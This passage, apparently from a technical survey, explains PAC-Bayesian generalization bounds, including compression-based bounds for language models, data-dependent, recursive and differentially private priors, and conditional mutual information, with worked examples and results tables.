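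In exchange, the bound limits the expected loss only on new next tokens drawn for contexts already in the training text, not on new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this loss is still informative, because many different tokens can follow most contexts. An approximation to it correlated at 97.9% with GPT-2's accuracy on other tasks. But GPT-2 comes in only four sizes, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate well.

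*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) also used rounded models and argued that the guarantees improve with scale if model size and training data grow together. But rounding produces a code whose length is proportional to the number of parameters, however little the model has learned.

### Coding what the model learned

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by coding the training process. An older method, prequential coding, sends the training data one batch at a time and uses the current model's predictions to compress each batch. The receiver trains an identical model on the same data. The code does not depend on the number of parameters, but it must specify every unpredictable detail of the text, including those the model never learns.

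In requential coding, a student model generates training batches, and a teacher model trained on real data chooses among them. Sender and receiver share a random number generator, so both can produce the same batches, and the message only has to identify the chosen one. This takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions. If the predictions agree, identifying a batch takes only a few bits. The receiver can rebuild the student from these messages without the teacher.

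For language models whose size and training data make the best use of a given computing budget, the code needs about 1 bit per parameter. For models with billions of parameters, Qiu and colleagues report tighter bounds than 4-bit rounding gives, even assuming that rounding does not affect the loss. Their bounds also tighten as the models grow. They trained the student on samples drawn directly from the teacher and calculated an upper limit on the expected code length, without carrying out the encoding, which can be prohibitively slow.

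The bound applies to the student, a full-size network whose loss stays close to the teacher's. This makes the student a much better substitute than a SubLoRA model, but the bound gives no guarantee for the teacher, which learned from the real data.

A common shortcut for estimating a model's information content is to take the prequential code length and subtract the number of bits the final model would need for the same data. Qiu and colleagues regard the result as only a rough estimate, because it does not come with a way to encode and decode the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives a similar difference, the prequential regret, a firmer basis by showing that the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters under the distribution that the training algorithm induces. It then uses this length to bound how far the error on a test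 set can exceed the training error.

### Small changes to a fixed model

If a model is already fixed, the code only has to describe what the researcher adds to it. The fixed model can be any size, provided that its training did not use the examples used to compute the bound.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this to models that learn from automatically checked answers. The method trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and rounds each parameter to one of a few levels. Training also sets the levels, so the code must include them. At 3 bits per parameter, an adapter with 1,000 parameters needs 3,000 bits, plus a few for the levels. If it made no errors on 10,000 problems, the bound on its error rate would be about 21%.

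*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) also rounds the parameters, then shortens the result with Brotli, a general-purpose file compressor. Brotli is lossless, so it lowers the bound without changing the model. In both cases the guarantee applies to the rounded parameters, so it covers the model in use if a researcher deploys exactly those parameters.

A prompt needs no rounding, because it is already a string of tokens. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), the hypothesis is the prompt, and the model's parameters stay fixed. With a uniform prior over 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt adds 216 to the numerator. If the prompt makes no errors on 1,000 examples, the limit on its error is 22%. A prior that favours plausible text can give a much lower limit. If a language model assigns each token of the prompt a probability of 1/20, the prompt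 adds 60, and the limit falls to 6.3%.

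## Priors learned from part of the sample

A PAC-Bayesian bound is loose when training moves the posterior far from the prior. In the earlier Gaussian case, with 10,000 examples and an average empirical error of 2%, a divergence of 500 gave a limit of 10.0% on the true error. A researcher who knew roughly where training would end could centre the prior there and get a much lower limit. One way to find out is to train on some of the examples first.

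### The bound for a split sample

Split the sample, without looking at it, into a first part S₁ and a second part S₂ with n₂ examples. Learn the prior P₁ from S₁ alone, train the posterior Q on all the examples, and compute the bound on S₂. If R̂₂(Q) is the average empirical error on S₂, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior satisfies

kl(R̂₂(Q) ‖ R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√n₂/δ))/n₂,

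a form that Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2022) write out in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*.

The proof is the ordinary PAC-Bayesian proof with S₁ held fixed. For any particular S₁, the prior P₁ is a fixed distribution and S₂ is still an independent sample from D, so we can exchange the averages over hypotheses and samples as before. The bound therefore fails with probability at most δ, whatever S₁ turned out to be. The posterior may depend on both parts because the bound covers all posteriors at once. (Priors that depend on the whole sample need a further device, such as differential privacy or exchangeability.)

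Suppose a prior learned from 5,000 of the 10,000 examples reduces the divergence from 500 to 5, and the posterior still has an average error of 2% on the other 5,000. The numerator falls from 508.3 to 12.9 while the denominator only halves, so the limit drops from 10.0% to 3.2%.

With these figures, a plain holdout gives a still lower limit. If a hypothesis trained on the first half alone errs on 2% of the second half, the relative-entropy form of the holdout bound limits its true error to 2.5%, and exact inversion gives 2.4%. The numerator in the relative-entropy form is ln(1/δ), or 3.0. The PAC-Bayesian numerator also includes ln(2√n₂), so the PAC-Bayesian limit would be 2.9% even with a divergence of zero. The split prior lets the second half improve the predictor too, but the posterior's average error on the second half would have to fall to about 1.5% to bring the limit down to 2.5%.

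### When the smaller divergence is worth the lost examples

Using half of the sample for the prior doubles the effect of every term in the numerator. In the Gaussian example, if the empirical error stays the same, the split lowers the bound only when the new divergence is below 246. If 9,000 examples go into the prior, the divergence has to be below 44. If the original divergence was only 10, a prior learned from half of the sample has to reduce it to about 1 for the split to help.

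Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor proposed splitting the sample in this way for support vector machines in 2007, and a longer article by Parrado-Hernández and others followed in 2012. According to *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020), the idea was already implicit in the luckiness framework. For a linear classifier, the researcher trains on the first part of the sample and centres a Gaussian prior on the resulting weight vector, so the prior's mean already points in roughly the right direction.

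The earlier margin example shows how accurate that direction has to be. A classifier w had a margin of 0.2 on 1,000 examples. With the prior centred at zero and the posterior at 12w, the divergence was 72 and the limit on the average error was 10.3%. If w₁ is the classifier learned from the first 500 examples and the prior is centred at 12w₁ instead, the divergence becomes 144(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between w₁ and w.

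| Angle between w₁ and w | KL divergence | Limit on average error |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 4.9 | 4.5% |
| 30° | 19.3 | 7.6% |
| 60° | 72 | 17.5% |

The split helps if the angle is less than about 39°. At 60° the divergence is no smaller than before, so the researcher gives up half of the sample with no benefit. In practice, Ambroladze and co-workers often obtained much tighter bounds this way than with generic priors, but *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gain did not always outweigh the loss of data.

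### Fixing the split before seeing the sample

A compression bound has to cover every subset the learner might have picked after seeing the sample. With a split prior, the researcher chooses the split independently of the examples, such as by taking the first 5,000 or drawing positions at random. The bound then has only one subset to cover, so it contains no binomial coefficient.

If the researcher instead searched for the 5,000 examples that gave the best prior, the union bound would add ln C(10,000, 5,000), about 6,927, to the numerator. In the Gaussian example, the limit would rise from 3.2% to 78%. If the researcher chose only the size of the split afterwards, from ten sizes fixed in advance, the union bound would add ln 10 and the limit would rise from 3.2% to 3.3%.

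A short list of subsets is a compromise between a single split and a free choice of subset. *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound* (2016) builds its hypotheses from many small subsamples of the training data, which it describes as a kind of sample compression. Suppose we have 1,000 examples. We list 100 sets of 50 positions in advance, train a classifier on each set, and test each classifier on the 950 examples it has not seen. We can use a uniform prior over the list because the list does not depend on the sample, even though the classifiers do. If we put the whole posterior on one classifier and it makes no errors on its 950 test examples, the bound on its error rate is 1.2%. The bound is 22% for a compression scheme that may choose any 50 of the 1,000 examples. The drawback of the short list is that each classifier learns from only 50 examples, so there may be no good classifier to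 choose.

### The oracle prior, and how data can beat it

For some bounds we can say exactly which prior is best. Dziugaite and colleagues study linear PAC-Bayesian bounds, whose average depends on the prior only through the average divergence. They credit John Langford and Avrim Blum with first choosing the prior to minimise the average bound, in 2003. The solution is the prior that Catoni also identified, the average P* of the learner's posteriors over all samples. For any other prior P,

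average of KL(Q‖P) = average of KL(Q‖P*) + KL(P*‖P),

and the last term is zero only if P equals P*. Dziugaite and colleagues call P* the oracle prior, since it depends on the unknown D.

One might expect that a prior built with full knowledge of D could gain nothing from a few examples. Dziugaite and colleagues proved that it sometimes can. With the oracle prior, the average divergence is the mutual information I between the sample and the hypothesis. Now reserve the first m examples for the prior, and let the prior be the average posterior over all samples that begin with those m examples. The average divergence is then I_m, the information that the remaining examples provide about the hypothesis when the first m are already known. If leaving out the first m examples does not change the average empirical error, the new prior gives a lower average bound when

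(I_m + ln(1/δ))/(n − m) < (I + ln(1/δ))/n.

If we leave aside the small ln(1/δ) terms, the first m examples must therefore provide more than their share, m/n, of the total information. They never do if the learner ignores the order of its examples, because each example then provides at least as much information, given the earlier ones, as the one before it. So a prior learned from part of the sample can improve on the oracle prior only if some examples influence the learner more than others.

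Dziugaite and colleagues constructed such a case by adapting a problem from Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter. In each of the 100 examples, the input combines a few features that reveal the label with 1,000 features of pure noise. The learner goes through the examples once. It multiplies the t-th input by its label and by a step size of 1/t, and adds the result to the weights. It then adds Gaussian noise to the weights of the noise features.

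The first few examples have by far the largest steps, so their random features have a lasting effect on the weights, one that no prior can predict from D alone. The t-th example contributes variance proportional to 1/t², so the first 24 examples account for 98% of the total. With the oracle prior, the average bound is above 1 and therefore vacuous. If the prior may depend on the first 24 examples and the bound is computed from the other 76, the average bound is at most about 0.15. The learner trains on all 100 examples in both cases.

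Both priors require knowledge of D, so the example proves something about the best possible bounds but does not offer a method. In practice, split priors usually help simply because the alternative, a generic prior centred at zero or at random starting weights, may be very far from the oracle.

### Networks trained by gradient descent

The step size in the example imitates stochastic gradient descent, where the early part of training also has a large influence. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore tested data-dependent priors on image classifiers trained in this way. The posterior was a Gaussian centred at w, the weights after training on all n images. The prior was a Gaussian centred at w_α, the weights from a second run on just the first fraction α of the images. If both have the same fixed width, the size of the divergence term depends on

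|w − w_α|²/((1 − α)n).

Two independent training runs can end with very different weights, even on the same data. To prevent this, both runs started from the same weights and processed the first αn images in the same order. With this shared start, the weights from a run on a fraction of the images predicted the final weights fairly well.

The researchers also tested how much knowing D would improve a prior. They approximated the data-dependent oracle prior by letting the second run continue on images not used in the first run. This brought the prior's centre closer to the final weights when α was small, but by α = 0.4 the centre learned from the first images alone was just as close in all three combinations of network and data set.

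In all three cases, the lowest bound came from a prior that used some data. For MNIST it was about 11% at δ = 0.05, compared with the earlier 46% for a compressed network. The new bound applies to a Gibbs predictor that adds noise to the trained weights. The bound became looser the longer training continued, because runs that stopped at a lower training error ended at weights that the prior predicted less well, and this outweighed the better fit. Dziugaite and colleagues found that adjusting the prior's width separately for each weight would hardly have helped. They used an idealised calculation in which the widths depended on the posterior in a way that a valid bound does not allow.

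Dziugaite and colleagues obtained much lower bounds when they trained the posterior to minimise the bound itself. For a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers, a prior centred at the random starting weights gave a bound of 30.3% and an error of 11.6% on fresh images. A prior learned from 70% of the training images reduced the bound to 3.1% and the error to 2.2%. In 2019 Omar Rivasplata and co-workers had reported a bound of 2.3% for the same architecture using a prior that did not depend on the data, but Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce this result, even after corresponding with Rivasplata's group. On CIFAR-10, the best predictor had a bound of about 23% and an error of about 20%, compared with an error of 16% after ordinary training.

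The posterior's error kept falling as α, the fraction of the images used to learn the prior, increased to about 0.9. At that point the remaining images are mainly used to test the result, so the method is close to an ordinary holdout. Unlike in a holdout, they can also be used to adjust the predictor, as long as the adjustment is small enough to keep the divergence low.

### Testing on both halves

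A single split measures the empirical error on only part of the sample. Cross-bounding uses all of it, as Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019) show in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*. They learn one prior, P₁, from the first half and another, P₂, from the second half, and train a single posterior Q on everything. P₁ is a valid prior for testing Q on the second half, and P₂ for testing it on the first. If each of these two bounds gets half of δ, adding them gives

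kl(R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P₁) + KL(Q‖P₂) + 2 ln(4√(n/2)/δ))/n,

where R̂(Q) is now the average error on all n examples. Mhammedi and colleagues state a version with a smaller logarithmic term.

The denominator is n again, but the numerator now contains two divergences, so the complexity term is the average of the terms from two single splits. In the Gaussian example, with a divergence of 5 from each prior, the limit is 3.2%, the same as with one split. Cross-bounding protects against an unlucky split but does not reduce the complexity term on average. The bound that Bastian and colleagues use for random forests makes the averaging of the two terms explicit by giving them weights τ and 1 − τ.

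A second idea contributes more to the main theorem of Mhammedi and colleagues. In many PAC-Bayesian bounds the largest term is roughly √(2R̂(Q)C/n), where C is the divergence plus a logarithm. This term stays large when labels are noisy, because no classifier can then have a low R̂(Q). Mhammedi and colleagues compare the posterior with a reference hypothesis trained on the other half of the data, and replace R̂(Q) in the square root with V, the average squared difference between their losses on each example. If both predictors err mostly on the same noisy examples, V is small even though the error rate is high.

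Bounding the reference hypothesis's own error adds a term of order at most 1/√n. This term does not contain the divergence, because the reference is a single hypothesis tested on data that were not used to choose it. For example, suppose n is 5,000, C is 60, the error rate is 20%, and the two losses differ on 2% of examples. The usual leading term is then 6.9 percentage points. The new leading term is 2.2 points, and the reference hypothesis adds about 1.5.

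They tested the theorem on eight standard data sets, using logistic regression with a Gaussian posterior and δ = 0.05. The table shows five of them.

| Data set | Examples | Error on fresh data | New bound | Relative-entropy bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 244 | 27.2% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 766 | 4.6% | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| Chess endgames | 2,556 | 4.4% | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Mushroom | 6,500 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
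| Adult | 24,130 | 16.8% | 19.5% | 23.4% |

The new bound was looser on the two smallest data sets and tighter on the other six. But the relative-entropy bound had a prior centred at zero, so these results combine the effects of learning priors and comparing losses. In additional experiments, learned priors also substantially improved the older bounds when the algorithm was stable.

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

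With a split prior, the bound does not reflect how much data went into the prior, so a distribution learned from 50 examples counts the same as one learned from 50,000. A researcher who updates the prior in several steps gets a bound based on the last batch alone. In Bayesian statistics, by contrast, the posterior from one batch becomes the prior for the next and retains all the earlier evidence. Wu and colleagues developed a similar method for PAC-Bayesian bounds.

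They start from an identity. For any number γ between 0 and 1,

R(Q) = [R(Q) − γR(P₁)] + γR(P₁).

Here R(P₁) is the average error of hypotheses drawn from P₁, the prior learned from S₁. Although P₁ is a prior for Q, it is also a posterior relative to P₀, a prior fixed before seeing any data. The ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound therefore applies to R(P₁) and can use the whole sample, including S₁. The resulting bound is then multiplied by γ.

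The term in square brackets is called the excess loss. To bound it, the researcher uses P₁ as the prior and computes the estimate on S₂ only. The value of γ must not depend on S₂ either, but the researcher can try several values fixed in advance and take a union bound over them, which loosens the final bound.

The excess loss can be negative, so the relative-entropy bound does not apply to it directly. For each example in S₂, take one hypothesis from Q and one from P₁. The first loss minus γ times the second is

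- 1 if only the hypothesis from Q errs,
- 1 − γ if both err,
- 0 if neither errs,
- −γ if only the hypothesis from P₁ errs.

Wu and colleagues write this difference as −γ plus a weighted sum of three quantities that are each 0 or 1. They bound each quantity with the relative-entropy form, using a third of the available δ for each. An ordinary bound for the range from −γ to 1 would not account for how little the differences usually vary.

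The researcher can then apply the same identity to R(P₁), and so on. She divides the sample into T parts, learns the t-th distribution from the first t parts, and uses parts t to T to bound its excess loss. Part t can both train and test the t-th distribution because that distribution is a posterior relative to the one before it. She divides δ equally among the T steps.

In the experiments, γ was always 1/2. With eight parts, the 60,000 MNIST training images were split into two parts of 469 images and six more that doubled in size up to 30,000. In a 2025 talk, also called *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, Seldin explains that the parts double because a small amount of data is enough to move the distribution to a good region, and half of the sample remains for the last step. The table shows one such sequence, with divergences calculated from rounded figures.

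| Step | Images in the bound | Divergence from previous step | Bound | Error on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 540 | 61.2% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 59,532 | 1,850 | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 58,125 | 290 | 26.7% | 12.0% |
| 6 | 52,500 | 50 | 18.5% | 10.4% |
| 8 | 30,000 | 20 | 15.8% | 9.7% |

The largest moves happen early, when nearly the whole sample is available for the bound and the result will have little weight. Each later step halves the contribution of the earlier ones, so the 61.2% from step 1 adds only 0.5 percentage points to the final 15.8%. By the last step, the denominator has fallen to 30,000, but the remaining movement is so small that the divergence adds little to the bound.

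Wu and colleagues compared the method with three older ones. The first used a prior chosen without using the data, the second used a prior learned from half of the images, and the third combined such a prior with an excess loss relative to a single reference hypothesis, as Mhammedi and colleagues had proposed.

| Method | MNIST bound | MNIST error | Fashion-MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
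| Prior without data | 45.7% | 33.5% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| Prior from half the images | 40.8% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 41.3% |
| The same, with excess loss | 19.2% | 15.1% | 34.2% | 28.5% |
| Recursive, 2 parts | 32.1% | 13.9% | 40.4% | 26.6% |
| Recursive, 8 parts | 15.8% | 9.7% | 24.2% | 19.2% |

With the sample split into only two parts, the recursive method had a lower error than the older methods but a looser bound than the older method that uses a reference hypothesis. Half of the bound on P₁ enters the final result, and that bound still included the full divergence of P₁ from an uninformed prior. With six or eight parts, the recursive method had the lowest bound and the lowest error on each data set.

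Adding more parts would help little at this value of γ. The limit at each step is the bound on the excess loss plus half the previous limit. On MNIST the excess-loss bound had settled at about 7.4 percentage points. If it stayed there, further steps would bring the limit closer to 14.8% but not below it. Better choices of γ might help, but Wu and colleagues leave them for future work.

Training networks this way takes little extra computation, because each image trains only one of the distributions. If a method's training time grows faster than the sample size, several small training runs can take less time than one large run.

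The comparison also covers only one training procedure. All of its MNIST bounds are far above the 3.1% that Dziugaite and colleagues got from a single split, using 70% of the images to train the prior. They trained that prior by ordinary gradient descent, whereas Wu and colleagues trained each distribution in the sequence to minimise a PAC-Bayesian objective. Training the prior well can therefore matter more than retaining the evidence behind it, and these experiments do not combine the two.

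## Priors that depend on the whole sample

With a split prior, the examples used to choose the prior cannot also be used to compute the bound. A prior can instead depend on the whole sample if the bound includes a term for this dependence.

An inequality from Rivasplata and colleagues shows what that term has to cover. Let the prior P_S change with the sample S in any way at all. Let f(h) be the quantity that the PAC-Bayesian proof controls, such as λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) or n·kl(R̂(h) ‖ R(h)). Define ξ as the average of e^f over samples S and over hypotheses drawn from P_S. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

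average of f over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P_S) + ln(ξ/δ).

The proof uses Markov's inequality and the change of measure, as before. If the prior is fixed, we can bound ξ by averaging over samples first. If the prior depends on the sample, we need another way to bound it.

Suppose again that a researcher puts the whole prior on the hypothesis returned by the learner that memorises its 1,000 training labels. With λ = 100, ln ξ is 50, so the general inequality gives an error limit of (50 + ln 20)/100, or 53%. This limit is valid, unlike the 3.9% from the ordinary formula, but it is too high to be useful.

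### Choosing from a list of priors

The simplest solution is to write down a list of priors before seeing the data, give the j-th prior a share pⱼ of the allowed failure probability, and pick one afterwards. By the union bound, picking the j-th prior adds ln(1/pⱼ) to the numerator.

The width of a Gaussian prior is a natural thing to choose this way. The earlier formula assumed that prior and posterior had the same width. If the prior has width s, the posterior has width σ and the model has d parameters, the divergence is

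KL(Q‖P) = |w − w₀|²/(2s²) + (d/2)(σ²/s² − 1 − ln(σ²/s²)).

In the example with 10,000 training examples, an average empirical error of 2% and a divergence of 500 at equal widths, a model with 1,000 parameters has a best prior width of 1.41σ, which lowers the divergence to 347. Nobody could have known this width in advance, because it depends on how far training moved the centre. But a list of 100 widths, each 10% larger than the last, spans a factor of more than 12,000. With equal shares the list adds 4.6 to the numerator, and using the nearest listed width instead of the best one adds at most another 2.4. The limit on the true error falls from 10.0% to 8.2%. With a million parameters and the same distance, however, the best width would lower the divergence by only 0.25, which is less than the 4.6 the list adds, so using the list would raise the limit.

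Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy chose a prior's width from such a list in 2017, when they computed non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with far more parameters than training examples. Catoni uses the same method for λ in the linear form of the bound. His list contains the powers of a number such as 1.1, and the k-th power has a share of 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). In the Gaussian example, being able to choose λ after seeing the data raises the limit only from 17.9% to 18.0%.

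A list of priors is equivalent to a single fixed prior P, the mixture of all the listed priors Pⱼ weighted by their shares pⱼ. For every hypothesis h, P(h) is at least pⱼPⱼ(h), so KL(Q‖P) is at most KL(Q‖Pⱼ) + ln(1/pⱼ). The ordinary theorem with the prior P therefore gives the same result. The term ln(1/pⱼ) is small enough for a list to work for the width of the prior, but not for its centre in a large network. An equally weighted list with ten possible values for each of a million coordinates would add 2.3 million to the numerator.

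### Private priors

Differential privacy was developed to protect the people whose records are in a data set. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is small, the output reflects the distribution behind the data much more than it reflects any single example, which is also what we want from a prior.

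Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, proved that if an ε-differentially private algorithm chooses the prior P_S from all n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior satisfies

kl(R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P_S) + ln(4√n/δ))/n + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

The proof compares the real sample with a fresh one that had no influence on the prior. On the fresh sample, the ordinary bound fails with probability at most δ₀. For a chosen allowance α, the max-information κ is the smallest number for which every event involving the prior and the real sample has probability at most e^κ times its probability with the fresh sample, plus α. The bound therefore fails on the real sample with probability at most e^κδ₀ + α. Setting α to δ/2 and δ₀ to e^(−κ)δ/2 makes this total δ, and the smaller δ₀ adds κ to the bound's numerator. Cynthia Dwork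 and co-workers had already shown that κ is at most nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(2/α)/2) for a private algorithm, which gives the last two terms of the theorem.

*From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) reduced the first of these terms from nε²/2 to nε²/8. In the Gaussian example, suppose that a private prior with ε = 0.1 lowers the divergence from 500 to 5. The older result adds 64.8 to the numerator and gives an error limit of 4.3%, while the newer one adds 26.1 and gives 3.5%. A prior learned from half the sample gave 3.2% with the same divergence. With ε = 1, the private prior's limit is 46% under the older result and 19% under the newer one.

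More data alone does not solve this problem. For a fixed ε, the leading part of κ grows in proportion to n, so dividing by n leaves a constant ε²/8. Lampert and colleagues conclude that stronger privacy is the more promising way to get a good bound, although a larger sample allows more noise without making the prior useless.

The prior must be informed by the data as well as private. One option is to draw its centre from a Gibbs posterior. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a single draw is 2λ/n-differentially private, so with 10,000 examples and ε = 0.1, λ can be at most 500. Sampling exactly from this distribution is intractable for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy instead used a form of gradient descent with added noise, whose output approaches a sample from the Gibbs posterior, and proved that the bound needs only a small correction if the result is close enough to a private one. They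 reported non-vacuous bounds, but Lampert and colleagues object that the guarantee did not formally cover the approximation used in practice.

The usual private method for training neural networks is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to every update. It satisfies only a weaker definition of privacy, in which the probability of an output may change by a small amount δ′ beyond the factor e^ε. Lampert and colleagues extended the max-information limits to this definition, with explicit constants. They also proved that no such limit exists if α is below nδ′. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, δ′ must therefore be below about 4 in ten million. A related definition based on the Rényi divergence avoids this restriction, and they used it for most of their experiments. The table shows their bounds after further training of the posterior.

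| Images | Parameters | Prior | Empirical error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 million | Fixed | 10.4% | 32.5% |
| | | Private, each image used once | 16.3% | 27.3% |
| | | Private, several passes | 14.4% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | Fixed | 59.1% | 73.8% |
| | | Private, several passes | 53.4% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 million | Fixed | – | vacuous |
| | | Private, several passes | 62.9% | 78.2% |
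| CIFAR-10 | 13.2 million | Fixed | – | vacuous |
| | | Private, several passes | 64.8% | 75.7% |

For the best MNIST bound, the max-information makes up about four-fifths of the complexity term. The private priors gave lower bounds than the fixed ones in every case, but priors learned from part of the sample have given much lower bounds still, about 3% for MNIST and 23% for CIFAR-10. Lampert and colleagues reply that using such a prior leaves its own training unexplained, and that the result is close to a holdout test of the prior. Their own bound covers the whole learning process. They also warn against treating their results as a guide for practitioners.

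### A stable Gibbs prior

Rivasplata and colleagues limit ξ directly for a prior that itself has the form of a Gibbs posterior computed from the full sample. Replacing one example changes any hypothesis's empirical error by at most 1/n, so it changes the prior density of that hypothesis by at most a factor of e^(2λ/n). This stability leads to the bound

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P_S) + 2(1 + 2λ/√n) + ln((1 + √e)/δ))/√n.

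The bound has no ln n term, unlike many PAC-Bayesian bounds. A learner can use the prior as the posterior, which makes the divergence zero. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is then 10 percentage points for λ = 100 and 26 points for λ = 500. At this sample size, each unit of divergence adds one percentage point, because the bound divides it by √n instead of n.

The same paper has a bound for linear regression that holds with probability one, so a researcher could use it to choose from countably many priors without dividing δ among them. But the formula contains the lowest achievable true loss and the eigenvalues of the inputs' true covariance matrix, so nobody can calculate it from the sample alone.

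### Priors that depend on the unknown distribution

Because a prior may depend on the distribution D, Catoni can use a localised prior with density proportional to P(h)e^(−λR(h)), which favours hypotheses with a low true error R(h). Nobody can compute this prior, but the bound requires only its divergence from the posterior, and an upper limit on that divergence can be calculated from the data.

In 2013 Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor found a particularly simple limit, which Dziugaite and Roy restate. Let Q be the Gibbs posterior and P* the localised prior with the same λ. The two densities differ only in whether they contain the true or the empirical error, and the convexity of the exponential function gives

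KL(Q‖P*) ≤ λ × (average of R − R̂ over Q − average of R − R̂ over P*).

The PAC-Bayesian theorem with prior P* limits both averages. Writing L for ln(2√n/δ), the first is at most √((KL(Q‖P*) + L)/(2n)) and the second is at least −√(L/(2n)). Solving for the divergence gives

KL(Q‖P*) ≤ λ²/(2n) + λ√(2L/n).

The bound no longer contains any unknown quantities. For 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and λ = 500, the divergence is at most 33, and the true error exceeds the empirical error by at most 4.5 percentage points. For the same posterior, the stable-prior bound on this difference was 26 points.

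Dziugaite and Roy point out a weakness of this approach. For a given λ, the bound is the same for every distribution, so it must be large if the Gibbs posterior would overfit on even one of them. They report that networks sampled at high values of λ overfit images with random labels but not images with real ones. With λ = 10,000 in the example above, the bound allows a gap of 52 percentage points, whatever the labels.

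Catoni's own bounds keep more information from the sample. Let G be the Gibbs posterior, which we can calculate, and P* the localised prior, which we cannot. On average over samples, any posterior Q satisfies

KL(Q‖P*) ≤ KL(Q‖G) + λ(R(Q) − R̂(Q)).

The last term contains the gap we want to bound, so we can move it to the other side of the PAC-Bayesian inequality if λ is small compared with n. If Q is G, the remaining divergence is zero. The average true error of the Gibbs posterior is then at most its average empirical error divided by 1 − 2λ/n, for λ below n/2. For example, with 1,000 examples, λ = 100 and an average empirical error of 20%, the average true error is at most 25%.

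A bound that holds with high probability is looser. Catoni gives an example with 1,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and a lowest empirical error of 20%. The "empirical dimension" is 10, meaning that λ times the difference between the Gibbs posterior's empirical error and the lowest empirical error never exceeds 10. The localised bound on the true error is 33.2%, compared with 35.5% for the corresponding bound with a fixed prior. Localisation reduces the main part of the complexity term from 52 to 20, but it also doubles the term for δ and makes the denominator smaller.

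The gain is therefore modest at this sample size, and Catoni advises practitioners to try the simplest bounds first. Localisation is still important theoretically. Catoni argued that local bounds could hardly be obtained from union bounds alone, in reply to some statisticians who had claimed that PAC-Bayesian theory could prove nothing essential beyond what the union bound gives.

### Priors that cannot tell training examples from ghost examples

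For thresholds, Grünwald and colleagues used a prior that depends on the double sample but not on which member of each pair is the training example. Jean-Yves Audibert had called such priors almost exchangeable in his 2004 doctoral thesis, and Catoni also studied them.

These priors also remove the need for noise. Given the n pairs, there are only 2ⁿ possible training samples, so a deterministic algorithm can return at most 2ⁿ hypotheses. If the prior is spread evenly over those hypotheses and the posterior is concentrated on the one returned, the divergence between them is at most n ln 2, even if the parameters are continuous. This limit is finite but too large for a useful error bound. The divergence is much smaller if most training samples lead to the same few hypotheses.

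For an ordinary prior, the lowest possible average divergence is the mutual information between the sample and the hypothesis. For an almost exchangeable prior, it is the conditional mutual information (CMI), which Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) introduced in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*. A fair coin toss decides which member of each pair goes into the training sample. The CMI measures how much someone who knows all 2n examples can learn about the coin tosses from the learned hypothesis. It is zero for an algorithm that always returns the same hypothesis and n ln 2 for one whose entire training sample can be recovered from the hypothesis it returns.

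Ordinary mutual information can be infinite even for a harmless learner. For example, if the inputs are real numbers and a threshold learner returns the smallest positive example, the hypothesis reveals that number to infinitely many decimal places. To someone who already knows both members of each pair, revealing one training example reveals only the result of one coin toss, which is ln 2 nats of information. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020) proved in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* that bounds based on conditional mutual information are tighter than those based on ordinary mutual information.

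For losses between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou show that the average gap between true and empirical error is at most √(2·CMI/n). If the algorithm never makes training errors, its average true error is at most 3·CMI/n. The earlier limit on the divergence for compression schemes also applies to the CMI. For the threshold learner with 1,000 examples, that limit is 7.6, so the average gap is at most 12 percentage points and the average true error is at most 2.3%.

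These limits apply to an average over samples. Steinke and Zakynthinou also bound the average squared gap, and applying Markov's inequality to that gives a bound for a single sample. For the threshold learner with δ = 0.05, this bound limits the gap to 70 percentage points, whereas the ordinary compression bound limits the error itself to 1.0% with the same confidence.

Grünwald and colleagues obtained a better dependence on δ. They also showed that the divergence term can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n in some noisy problems, such as those where every label has the same chance of being flipped. A separate term of order 1/√n, which does not include the divergence, remains because the empirical error of even a single fixed hypothesis fluctuates by that much. The divergence in their theorem is an average over imaginary ghost samples, so a researcher needs an upper bound on it,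 such as the one for compression schemes.

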